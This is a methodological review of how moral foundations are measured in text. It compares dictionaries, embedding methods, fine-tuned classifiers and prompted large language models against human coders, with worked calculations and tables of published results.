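The usual score is the number of matches divided by the length of the text, times 100. Care, Loyalty, Authority and Purity each get 1 / 28 × 100 = 3.6, and Fairness gets 0. Two of the four foundations with matches are among the three actually in the text, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. If each label must also be in the right sentence and at the right pole, only "betrayed" counts, and precision falls to 1/4, recall to 1/5 and F1 to 0.22.

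Each premise fails once here. "Sick" has more than one sense, "without" reverses "care", and the list doesn't cover "more than their share". Such errors matter more in a short text, and Hopp and colleagues advise caution with any word count on headlines or tweets. One stray "sick" would matter less in a long sermon, but length wouldn't help with a year of reports about hospitals, where the word would keep recurring.

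Some researchers divide by the number of moral words instead of the length. The two formulas can give opposite impressions. In the example below, both texts have 100 words:

| | Care words | Other moral words | Care score by length | Care as a share of moral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Second text | 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 20% |

The second text has twice as much Care language by the first formula and less than half as much by the second. Both formulas are legitimate, but the first measures how much a writer talks about care, while the second measures how much of their moral language concerns it. Rehbein and colleagues complain that studies rarely discuss or justify the choice.

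### Dictionaries against trained readers

Rehbein and colleagues compared dictionary scores with human labels on German election manifestos from 2021. They extracted what each of six parties had written about migration, culture and the media, for a total of 18 texts. Two trained coders marked every value, act or goal that a party presented as moral or immoral. Four coders then assigned foundations to the marked passages. The researchers kept a label when at least three of the four coders agreed, which happened for about 80% of the passages.

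The researchers tried the MFD, MFD2 and eMFD on an English translation of the manifestos. They also tried the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary, which was designed for political text. Scores from the two coders' markings correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. No dictionary's scores correlated significantly with the coders' scores on all four foundations that the coders had found. The English political dictionary came closest, with three. When the researchers divided the scores by the number of moral words instead of by text length, hardly any significant correlations remained.

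Their examples show what went wrong:

- The coders counted "the right to family reunification" as Care, "barrier-free accessibility" as Fairness and "preserving Germany's cultural identity" as Loyalty. The dictionaries mostly missed passages like these.
- "Fighting the causes of flight" did raise a Care score, but at the negative pole, because of the word "fighting".
- The MFD gave the Green party a high Authority score, partly because of a sentence about journalists' need for legal certainty.
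- The coders found no Purity at all. The dictionaries found some, in passages about sick pay and working conditions for artists.

The researchers trace the last error to the words "sickness", "preserve" and "exploited", which they describe as Purity entries in the MFD. The 2009 article lists "preserve" and "exploited" only under Care, so more than one edition seems to be in use. A study that reports "MFD scores" should therefore specify which edition it used.

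Rehbein and colleagues conclude that dictionaries are not a valid way to examine morality in text. Their statistics alone do not justify such a broad conclusion. With 18 texts, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant, so a moderately good dictionary could easily fall short. The high correlation between the coders also slightly overstates their agreement, because both sets of scores seem to rest on the same agreed foundation labels. It mainly shows that the two coders marked similar passages.

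The wording of the manifestos is stronger evidence. Only about a fifth of the marked passages named an abstract value such as freedom. The rest described acts and goals, usually in ordinary language, and no reasonable list of moral words would contain "accessibility" or "reunification". The third premise fails here, and a longer list can't easily fix that. The problem may be less severe in texts that name virtues and sins openly. Rehbein and colleagues recall that the MFD's creators turned to sermons because they had no success with politicians' convention speeches. Later users have mostly ignored this warning.

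Even when a dictionary includes a word, two writers may mean different things by it. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, compared how liberal and conservative politicians use moral terms within their surrounding sentences. Both sides used the same terms but attached different meanings to them. They conclude that politicians compete over what a value means more than over which values to promote. For example, one candidate may call a tax fair because everyone pays the same rate, and another because the rich pay more. A word count would show that they care equally about fairness, which may be true, but it would miss their disagreement about what is fair.

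A moral word also doesn't always express the writer's own view. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative member of the German parliament who said that the Greens had already been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. A dictionary-based count would add "fair" to the conservative's Fairness score.

### Measuring closeness between words

One way round the limits of a fixed list is to measure how similar a text's words are to the words on it. To do this, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A model learns the numbers from a huge collection of text, in such a way that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

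cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let "care" be (4, 1, 1) and "harm" be (4, −1, 1). Their dot product is 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 16. Each vector has length √18, so the cosine is 16 / (√18 × √18) = 0.89. If the unrelated word "invoice" is (0, 0, 3), its cosine with "care" is 3 / (√18 × 3) = 0.24.

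It may seem strange that "care" is so close to its opposite. But the model learns from neighbouring words, and people write about care and harm in the same settings. Either word can appear near "child", "patient" or "animal", and a sentence about caring for a child often needs only one change to become a sentence about harming one. In the example, the first number represents this shared subject matter and only the second separates the opposites. (The numbers in a real embedding seldom have such a tidy interpretation.)

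The closeness of a word's vector to that of "care" is a fair sign that the word relates to the Care/Harm foundation, but it doesn't reliably show whether the word belongs to the care pole or the harm pole.

### An axis between the poles

Subtracting one pole from the other helps to separate them. "Care" minus "harm" is (0, 2, 0), because everything the two words share cancels out. The difference works as an axis that runs from harm to care, and the cosine between a word and this axis shows which end the word leans towards:

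| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "care" | Cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| care | (4, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| harm | (4, −1, 1) | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| rescue | (3, 2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| torture | (3, −2, 0) | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| patient | (4, 0, 1) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| invoice | (0, 0, 3) | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The axis places "rescue" and "torture" well apart, although both are fairly close to "care". But it gives "patient" and "invoice" the same score, and only the plain cosine shows that "patient" is related to care. Researchers need both measures to determine how much a text concerns a foundation and which pole it is about.

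An axis built from a single pair of words would be unreliable, since "care" has other senses, as in "I don't care". A method called SemAxis therefore averages the vectors of many words for each pole, then subtracts one average from the other. All the words count equally, so a mild word like "slap" affects the axis as much as "murder" does.

### Three ways to score a text with vectors

**Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR)**, which Justin Garten and others introduced, averages the vectors of all the words that a dictionary lists for a foundation, averages the vectors of the words in the text, and takes the cosine between the two averages. If the list consists of "care" and "rescue", its average is (3.5, 1.5, 0.5). A text with only "patient" and "invoice" has an average of (2, 0, 2). The cosine is 0.74, although neither of the text's words is on the list.

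This relaxes the third premise considerably. In the council text, "nurses" would probably raise the Care score even though the MFD doesn't list it. The other two premises remain. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so the vector for "honor" blends the senses of integrity, rank and chastity. Averaging also ignores word order, so "The council betrayed the residents" and "The residents betrayed the council" get the same score.

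DDR should also do better on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus than on ordinary tweets, because researchers selected many of the corpus's tweets using seed-word scores, which are nearly the same measurement as DDR.

**Contextualized Construct Representations (CCR)** uses questionnaire items instead of word lists. A language model converts the text and each item for a foundation into vectors. The text's score for that foundation is the average cosine similarity between its vector and the item vectors. Because the model processes whole sentences, "fair" can have different vectors in a sentence about taxes and a sentence about the weather. The items have also been tested in ways that word lists usually have not.

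However, the items state a person's beliefs, and many moral texts do not. "The council betrayed its own residents" clearly expresses Loyalty, but has little in common with a statement of pride in one's country. The similarity scores may also depend more on a shared subject than on a shared value. One Equality item in the MFQ-2 is about everybody having the same income, and an article against equal incomes would probably resemble it closely. CCR also inherits the weaknesses of the questionnaire, whose weakest items are those for Purity.

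**Vec-tionaries** combine the eMFD with an axis. *Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* gives the procedure:

1. Take each word's eMFD weight for a foundation and attach the sign of its sentiment value. If "kill" has a Care weight of 0.40 and a sentiment of −0.70, it gets −0.40.
2. Look up the word's embedding.
3. Search for the axis whose cosines with all 3,270 words come closest to these signed weights.

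Unlike in SemAxis, words with larger weights affect the result more. A text gets three scores for each foundation. Strength is the average absolute cosine between its words and the axis, valence is the average with the sign kept, and ambivalence is the variance. With the invented vectors, a text consisting of "rescue" and "torture" has a strength of 0.55, a valence of 0 and an ambivalence of 0.31. These scores distinguish it from a text with no Care words, which a single balance score would not do.

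The developers tested the method on 2,000 tweets about COVID-19 for each foundation. They asked 3,473 people to compare pairs of tweets and choose the one that expressed a pole more strongly, then used the answers to rank the tweets. The vec-tionary's ranking was closer than the eMFD's to the human ranking for Care, Loyalty and Authority, but the difference was not significant for Fairness and Purity.

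The improvement is real but starts from a low level. In one comparison for Care, the vec-tionary's overlap with the human ranking was a third higher than the eMFD's, but the scores were only 0.16 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. The developers had also picked most of the tweets for their high eMFD scores, which may have left the eMFD with little variation to rank them by. The signs also come from sentiment, which is an unreliable guide to polarity.

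### A lexicon for Liberty

None of the three dictionaries covers Liberty. Araque and colleagues built a word list for it by two methods. The first takes a collection of documents divided in two and uses as seeds the words that are noticeably more frequent on one side than on the other. It then scores every other word by its total cosine similarity to one side's seeds minus its total similarity to the other's. The second method gives each word the label of the documents in which it mostly appears.

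They applied both methods to labelled tweets, two political forums on Reddit, and matching articles from Wikipedia and its conservative rival Conservapedia. They merged the resulting lists into a lexicon of 22,391 words. To test it, they trained a simple classifier to separate texts about liberty or oppression from neutral ones. The two kinds of text were equally common, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 50 out of 100.

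| What the classifier used | Black Lives Matter tweets | Election tweets | Facebook vaccine posts, trained on each set of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 frequent words, no lexicon | 51.8 | 51.8 | 51.2 and 49.7 |
| The merged Liberty lexicon | 52.4 | 50.6 | 52.4 and 42.9 |
| All the separate lexicons in one model | 54.1 | 53.8 | 54.4 and 53.8 |

On these tasks the merged lexicon did barely better than guessing, and once clearly worse, although Araque and colleagues describe it as generalizing well. It did much better at telling the two Reddit forums apart (67.5) and at telling Wikipedia from Conservapedia (89.3). However, treating Wikipedia as the libertarian side is doubtful, and a program can recognize an encyclopedia by its style without detecting any concern with liberty.

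The lexicon may not be the only problem. The crowd workers who labelled the tweets saw liberty or oppression in most of them, and no word list can predict labels that are close to arbitrary. A collection's subject also affects the values assigned to its words. In the lists from the Black Lives Matter tweets, words like "lawmaker", "elected" and "supporters" leaned more towards oppression than in the merged list. An analyst who used those values on routine election news would find oppression in it.

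### When a word list is good enough

Dictionaries are still useful for finding texts that people will then read. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) began with a dictionary of words that may indicate moralizing, including some, like "guise", that are moral only in some contexts. The researchers retrieved passages containing at least one of these words, and annotators decided which passages moralized. A false match takes an annotator a few seconds to reject and does not end up in the results. But passages without any listed word never reach the annotators, so a collection made this way can't show how common moralizing is.

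A word count is also defensible when the question is about vocabulary itself, such as whether newspapers use "treason" more often than they did thirty years ago. The conclusion must then be limited to vocabulary, because a rise in "treason" could reflect more concern with loyalty or just more spy trials.

An analyst who uses a word count to measure a foundation needs evidence from the texts being studied that the count reflects it. A modest check is to read about 200 randomly chosen matches in their sentences and record how many express the foundation, which estimates the word list's precision. Reading a sample of texts without matches gives an idea of how much the list misses. Both checks should be done separately for each group or period being compared, because a list distorts the comparison more when its accuracy differs between them than when it is equally poor for all.

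Translated word lists also need checking. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) translated its lists from English and had 47 German speakers rate how well each word represented its category. The lists measure appeals to intuition and evidence, not moral foundations. Many users of moral dictionaries do less checking than this, and it would catch a bad translation, but ratings of single words don't show what those words mean in a sentence.

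## Trained classifiers and large language models as coders

A trained classifier learns from whole texts that people have labelled, not from a list of moral words, so it can connect a phrase like "more than their share" with Fairness even though none of the words is moral by itself. Researchers usually start from BERT or a successor such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which are fairly small language models that have already learned to represent sentences as lists of numbers by predicting missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labelled examples.

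### From a text to a set of labels

A text can express several foundations, so the classifier gives each one a separate score between 0 and 1. It produces five scores if the labels ignore poles and ten if they include them. The scores need not add up to 1, because a high score for Care does not rule out Loyalty.

During training, a program compares each score *p* with the human label *y*, which is 1 if annotators saw the foundation and 0 if they did not. The usual penalty is:

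loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

When annotators have labelled a text as Loyalty, the penalty is 0.11 if the model's score for Loyalty is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The program then adjusts the model slightly to lower the average penalty and repeats this for thousands of examples.

The researcher turns scores into labels by setting a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores the complaint about the town council 0.81 for Care, 0.74 for Loyalty, 0.46 for Fairness, 0.38 for Authority and 0.03 for Purity, and human coders labelled it Care, Loyalty and Fairness. A threshold of 0.5 misses Fairness, 0.4 gives all three correct labels, and 0.3 wrongly adds Authority.

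F1 measures a classifier's performance at one threshold. Many studies also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Mformer and MoralBERT

Mformer, by Nguyen and colleagues, and MoralBERT, by Vjosa Preniqi and others, both date from 2024 and are the usual points of comparison. Mformer consists of five fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, one for each foundation, which learned from the Twitter and Reddit corpora and the news passages behind the eMFD. MoralBERT is a version of BERT that learned from the Twitter corpus and predicts the poles separately. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, bring together scores for both on several kinds of text:

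| Texts | Mformer, AUC | Mformer, F1 | MoralBERT, AUC | MoralBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

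Neither model was trained on texts like those in the last four rows. Mformer's AUC is only a little lower on the vignettes than on Reddit, but its F1 falls from 0.66 to 0.52. It still ranks the vignettes fairly well, so the threshold that suited social media is probably wrong for them. An analyst can correct this by labelling a small sample from the new source and choosing a threshold that works there. The ranking itself is poor on Portuguese comments, so changing the threshold won't fix the problem there.

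### Moving to another platform

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured the loss directly. They fine-tuned DeBERTa and tested it both on the platform it had learned from and on the other one. The figures are F1 scores:

| Foundation | Tweets, trained on tweets | Tweets, trained on Reddit | Reddit, trained on Reddit | Reddit, trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
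| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The average score falls from 0.74 to 0.60 on tweets and from 0.58 to 0.49 on Reddit. Some of this drop probably comes from differences in labelling rather than from the classifier. Different annotators labelled the two corpora with different guides, and researchers have to rebuild a Fairness label for Reddit from the Equality and Proportionality labels. A classifier trained on one team's labels will score lower when tested against another team's.

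Fu and Rizoiu's own system, CHARM, loses less performance on new sources. It starts from Llama 3.1-8B, a larger language model. Besides the moral labels, it learns from the words that annotators marked as their reasons, hate-speech labels, and scores from the word list for Curry's seven kinds of cooperation. Its AUC is 0.89 on the vignettes and 0.82 on the Brazilian comments, though its training data included some Portuguese tweets. Without the cooperation scores, its F1 on debate arguments drops from 0.54 to 0.43. Even with them, F1 is at most 0.54 on every new source except the vignettes, where it reaches 0.67.

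### Asking a language model for labels

A large language model can label text without any training examples. The researcher writes a prompt that contains a description of the task and the text to be labelled. Typically, the researcher tells the model to act as an expert in moral psychology, decide for each of the five foundations whether the text expresses it, and answer in a fixed format that a program can read.

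Small changes to the prompt can affect how well a model classifies text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the prompts in *MoVa* from four parts: the task, the instructions, the text and the answer format. They compared asking about one foundation at a time with asking about all five at once, mostly using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On Reddit comments, asking about all five together raised F1 for Authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for Purity from 0.14 to 0.38. Adding definitions, worked examples or a request for reasons did not significantly improve the results further.

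The likely explanation is that judging one foundation helps the model judge the others. When Chen and colleagues went back to separate questions but gave the model its answers for the other four foundations, F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29. In the council text, for example, a model asked only about Authority may apply that label because a council is an authority. If it also has to consider Loyalty and Fairness, it can assign the complaint to a foundation that fits better.

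Mformer beat this prompt on the three kinds of text Mformer was trained on. On four new sources, the prompt had a significantly higher AUC for all but debate arguments. Its best result was 0.96 on the vignettes, where Mformer scored 0.81. The vignettes are a favourable test, however, because each violates a single foundation by design, and they have been public since 2015, so they may have been in the model's training data.

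Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on up to 30,000 labelled examples. With 50 or 300 examples, the fine-tuned model often did worse on new sources than the same model with the prompt alone. With 30,000, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, but prompting without fine-tuning was still the best of the three methods in 12 of the 20.

Prompting also works for categories that lack a large labelled corpus. When asked about Liberty, GPT-4o-mini made one error on the vignettes. On rules of thumb about chatbot replies, it did about as well as models fine-tuned for that dataset.

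### One model with two very different scores

Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning is clearly better than prompting. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and all of them missed many moral texts. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), by the same researchers, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators and reports that the models typically ranked in the top quarter.

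Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both papers, and both use the Twitter corpus:

| Foundation | Cases missed, *The Moral Gap* | Cases missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* | False alarms, *The Moral Gap* | False alarms, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Purity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

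The prompts may have differed a little, but the main difference is in what counts as a true case. *The Moral Gap* follows Nguyen and colleagues in accepting a single annotator's vote, so a model that agrees with the other three of a tweet's four annotators is scored as missing a case. DeBERTa was trained on labels made by the same rule, so it could learn how readily a single annotator marks Loyalty. The prompted models had no information that one vote was enough.

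*Beyond Human Judgment* estimates the true labels instead. Its method, a variant of one by Dawid and Skene, treats each annotator as having a certain chance of spotting a real case and a certain chance of raising a false alarm. For each text:

P(present | answers) ∝ prevalence × the chance of each annotator's answer if the foundation is present

The same multiplication for "absent" gives a second product, and the two products are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of tweets express Loyalty, and each of three annotators marks Loyalty in half of the tweets that express it and in 5% of those that don't. One annotator marks Loyalty in a particular tweet and the other two do not.

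- Present: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
- Absent: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406

The chance that the tweet expresses Loyalty is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406), or 24%. A lone vote therefore usually counts as a mistake, which is more sensible than accepting every lone vote.

But the study treats each language model as one more annotator. Suppose a model spots 80% of real cases, wrongly marks 15% of the rest, and labels this tweet as a case. The two products become 0.0100 and 0.0061, and the chance rises to 62%. The model's own label has turned a probable mistake into a probable case, which then counts in the model's favour. Human annotators influence the standard too, but each read only some of the texts, while the model labelled them all. The study's ranking therefore probably favours the models, though it is hard to tell by how much.

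Its headline also fits the separate foundations better than the basic question of whether a text is moral at all. On that question, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked near the middle of the annotators for tweets and Reddit comments. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were near the bottom on Reddit, at the 14th percentile. (With only six Reddit coders, percentiles are coarse.)

*The Moral Gap* has a bias in the other direction. For DeBERTa, the reported miss rate and recall often do not add up to 1, although they must at any single threshold. The F1 scores therefore seem to come from a different threshold than the error rates, perhaps the one that gave the best F1. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to tune.

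Changing the prompt can achieve part of the same effect, however. When Skórski and Landowska rewrote their prompt to encourage more labels, Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 44% of the Loyalty tweets instead of 71%, but its false alarms rose from 7% to 27%. Its average F1 on tweets reached 0.59, close to the 0.60 of the DeBERTa model trained on Reddit. So the advantage of fine-tuning in their data depends largely on having labels from the platform under study. On Reddit, the rewritten prompt did not raise the average F1.

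### Closer to the consensus than a single reader

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly. They left out one annotator of the Reddit corpus at a time, treated the majority label of the rest as correct, and scored both the left-out annotator and the models against it. On comments about everyday life, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.66 and the annotators averaged 0.59.

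The result depended on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 0.66 when it first classified a comment as moral or not and then labelled the foundations in a second step. When it did both in one step, it scored 0.56, below the annotators. GPT-3.5 scored higher with one step (0.63) than with two, while Llama 3-70B, Mixtral, Mistral 7B and Llama 2-7B scored below the annotators with either prompt.

The texts were also easier to classify than usual. Bulla and colleagues dropped the comments on French politics because agreement was low, along with comments where annotators were unsure or split between moral and non-moral. About 5,600 of nearly 18,000 comments remained. With single-annotator labels and doubtful cases removed, being cautious about assigning moral labels lowers a model's score much less than it does in *The Moral Gap*.

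Their explanation for GPT-4's success is persuasive. The test treats something like an average reader's judgement as correct, and a model trained on text from millions of writers may be closer to that average than any one person is. Annotators lose points wherever their habits differ from those of the others, so GPT-4 can outscore them without detecting anything that people miss.

Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 did well on the harder foundations, and both had an F1 of about 0.2 for Authority. Some of the difficulty is in the labels. Ren and colleagues raised F1 by about 20% for Authority but only 7% for Fairness by modelling annotators individually, which suggests that annotators differ more in what they count as Authority than in what they count as Fairness.

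The results in the current version of the Reddit corpus paper agree with those of *The Moral Gap*. Trager and colleagues tested Llama 3-8B and Ministral-8B with and without examples in the prompt, and with light fine-tuning, and found that both performed worse than a fine-tuned BERT. These are small models, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

Much the same caution applies to all of these comparisons, because newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested. Even Fu and Rizoiu, writing in September 2026, used Qwen2.5-32B as one of their prompted baselines. Current models may well do better, but newer models are not always more accurate. On the news passages in *Beyond Human Judgment*, GPT-5 mini was only about as accurate as the average annotator for Loyalty and Authority, well behind Llama 4 Maverick.

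The best evidence on newer models comes from research outside Moral Foundations Theory. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding for 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. The recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and models and people had difficulty with the same texts. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. If the same is true of moral labels, a better model will not settle cases that the definitions leave open, such as whether Authority covers the abuse of power.

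### What the errors do to a count

*Beyond Human Judgment* ranks coders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases they find and the share of other texts they correctly leave unlabelled. On average, its models missed 19.4% of true cases and people missed 52.7%, but the models had more false alarms, at 16.1% against 10.1%. The models' balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 69% for people.

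Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight, however rare the label is. If 100 texts in 1,000 express a foundation, the same error rates give:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 81 | 47 |
| False alarms | 145 | 91 |
| Total reported | 226 | 138 |

Both totals are too high, and the models' total is more than double the true one. These errors also distort comparisons between forums. If a second forum has only 50 true cases in 1,000 texts, the models will count about 193, so the first forum will appear to have only 17% more of the foundation when it actually has twice as much.

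When the error rates are known, an analyst can undo this with a standard correction:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (share of true cases found − false-alarm rate)

For the first forum this gives (0.226 − 0.161) / (0.806 − 0.161) = 0.10, which is the correct value. As with word lists, researchers must estimate the error rates separately for each group, using hand-labelled texts from the same source.

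Texts can also be lost before they are coded. In additional experiments for the same paper, a content filter on one commercial service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. The rejected tweets are unlikely to be a random sample, so a study of hostile political talk could lose much of the language it is meant to measure.

### Texts in other languages

A researcher with Chinese texts can translate them and use an English tool, count words from a Chinese list, or use a model that handles several languages. Cheng and Hale (2025) compared these options in *Beyond English*. Their most realistic test used sentences from Chinese news sites, each with one correct foundation. Some methods left many sentences unlabelled, and the paper's accuracy figures seem to exclude those sentences, since accuracy is sometimes higher than the share of sentences labelled. The last column here multiplies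 accuracy by that share.

| Method | F1 | Sentences given a label | Right, out of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.27 | 100% | 27% |
| Chinese moral word list | 0.43 | 64% | 29% |
| Google translation, then Mformer | 0.47 | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, prompted in English | 0.53 | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on English labels | 0.65 | 62% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on English labels and their Chinese translations | 0.74 | 72% | 54% |

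Cheng and Hale conclude that language models work much better than translation. The F1 scores support this, but over all sentences the best Llama model is only slightly ahead of Mformer. The Llama model is more reliable when it gives a label, but it often gives none. Mformer also benefited from lenient scoring, which counted a sentence as correct if any predicted label was correct.

They also fine-tuned XLM-T, a smaller multilingual model, and report an F1 of 0.63. That figure includes credit for recognizing the absence of a foundation, so it is not comparable with the others. For sentences that expressed the foundation, the average F1 was 0.31. XLM-T improved with Chinese training data but needed about 1,600 labelled sentences to reach 0.70 on the same scale as the 0.63 figure.

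Many of the errors Cheng and Hale examined were cultural. Google Translate gave a word-for-word translation of a phrase that means staging an accident to claim compensation, so the reference to fraud was lost. The fine-tuned Llama model handled idioms better, but often labelled filial piety, the duty to respect and look after one's parents, only as Care. Chinese annotators tended to label it as Authority. They also associated corrupt politicians and exemplary civil servants with Purity, which the model rarely did.

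Some of these may come from the labels rather than the model. The news sentences originally had labels for China's official "core socialist values", such as patriotism and dedication, and five Chinese speakers then matched that scheme's categories of action to the five foundations. If they matched a whole category to Loyalty, some of its sentences may fit Authority better.

Fine-tuning a model on English labels can make it worse at coding text in other languages. In a smaller test on Italian tweets about immigration, it made the Llama model noticeably worse at Loyalty and Purity. An analyst working in a language other than English should therefore test a fine-tuned model against the untuned one before relying on it.

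### Does agreement show understanding?

High agreement tempts people to conclude that a model has understood what loyalty or purity is. The inference runs:

1. The model's labels match the majority's.
2. Only a coder that grasps the concept could match them so well.
3. So the model grasps the concept.

The second premise is doubtful. Researchers selected many of the tweets and Reddit comments for their resemblance to lists of moral words, so a classifier can score well by learning which words and topics go with which label. Fine-tuned classifiers perform worse on new platforms, which suggests that they do this to some extent.

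A model can also give a defensible label for poor reasons. *Beyond Human Judgment* lists some texts in which Claude Sonnet 4 found moral content and no annotator did, and counts them as human oversights. One is a comment about a therapist who should have known not to tell a client's secrets to a friend. The comment uses the word "immoral", so the annotators did miss something. But the model assigned all five foundations, including Purity on the ground that confidentiality is sacred, though the comment doesn't mention contamination or sacredness. This looks like the free association that Reinig and colleagues suspected in human annotators.

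*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asks people and models for both their ethical judgements and the principle behind each one, and treats the majority label as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth. This is a better test than labels alone, but it is still limited because a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its answer. People in Haidt's interviews similarly produced reasons after they had reached a verdict.

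A model can disagree with most annotators without misunderstanding the text. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labelled the rule "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as Liberty and the annotators did not, even though the rule clearly expresses that concern.

Some evidence suggests that models do more than match words. GPT-4o-mini could apply the Liberty foundation without fine-tuning, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 14 models distinguish the foundations internally in ways that align with human judgements. Neither result shows how reliably a model distinguishes the foundations in sentences that are hard to classify.

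A more direct test keeps most of the words and changes the meaning. For example, "The residents betrayed their own council" could be a complaint about defying authority, but "The council betrayed its own residents" could not. Likewise, a coder should change the pole of its Care label when "the sick went without care" becomes "the sick never went without care", and should drop the label when the sentence is about a shop that went without customers. An analyst would learn more about how well a model applies the foundations from a few hundred such pairs, written in the style of the texts under study, than from another point of F1 on the Twitter corpus.

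## Whether the instruments agree and what they show about left and right

Most analysts choose a published tool and trust that it measures what its name suggests, without writing test sentences for their own texts. One way to check this is to score the same texts with several tools. If the tools all measure Loyalty, they should roughly agree on which texts contain more of it.

In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) compared six instruments on 810 manifestos, containing 961,455 sentences, from 324 parties in 29 countries. The manifestos were in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. The instruments were the three dictionaries (MFD, MFD2 and eMFD), the classifier MoralBERT, and two embedding methods, DDR and CCR. DDR compares a text's words with a few seed words. CCR compares a text's sentences with questionnaire statements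 for the positive poles and with the Moral Foundations Vignettes for the negative ones. Each instrument gave every sentence ten scores, one for each pole of each foundation, and Stecker and Hopp averaged these over each manifesto.

### Six instruments on the same manifestos

For the main comparison, all six instruments scored the manifestos in English, in translation where necessary. Stecker and Hopp measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which depends only on how two instruments rank the texts. For any two manifestos, the instruments agree if both give the higher score to the same one:

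τ = (pairs they agree on − pairs they disagree on) / all pairs

A τ of 0 means that two rankings agree on the order of half the pairs, as they would by chance, and a τ of 0.6 means that they agree on 80%.

Most of the correlations between instruments were close to zero. The clearest exception was the correlation between the MFD and MFD2, which share much of their vocabulary. CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD, while DDR correlated with almost none of the other instruments. The eMFD did not correlate with the other two dictionaries, although all three work by looking up words. These figures are averages over the foundations, so agreement may be better for some foundations than for others.

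The instruments also disagree about how the foundations relate to each other:

| Instrument | Average score | Spread, as a share of the average | Correlations among its own ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | 0.05 | 93% | Close to 0 |
| MFD2 | 0.06 | 89% | Close to 0 |
| eMFD | 0.05 | 19% | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices |
| DDR | 0.43 | 7% | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.06 | 57% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
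| MoralBERT | 0.04 | 119% | −0.5 to 0.5, with no clear pattern |

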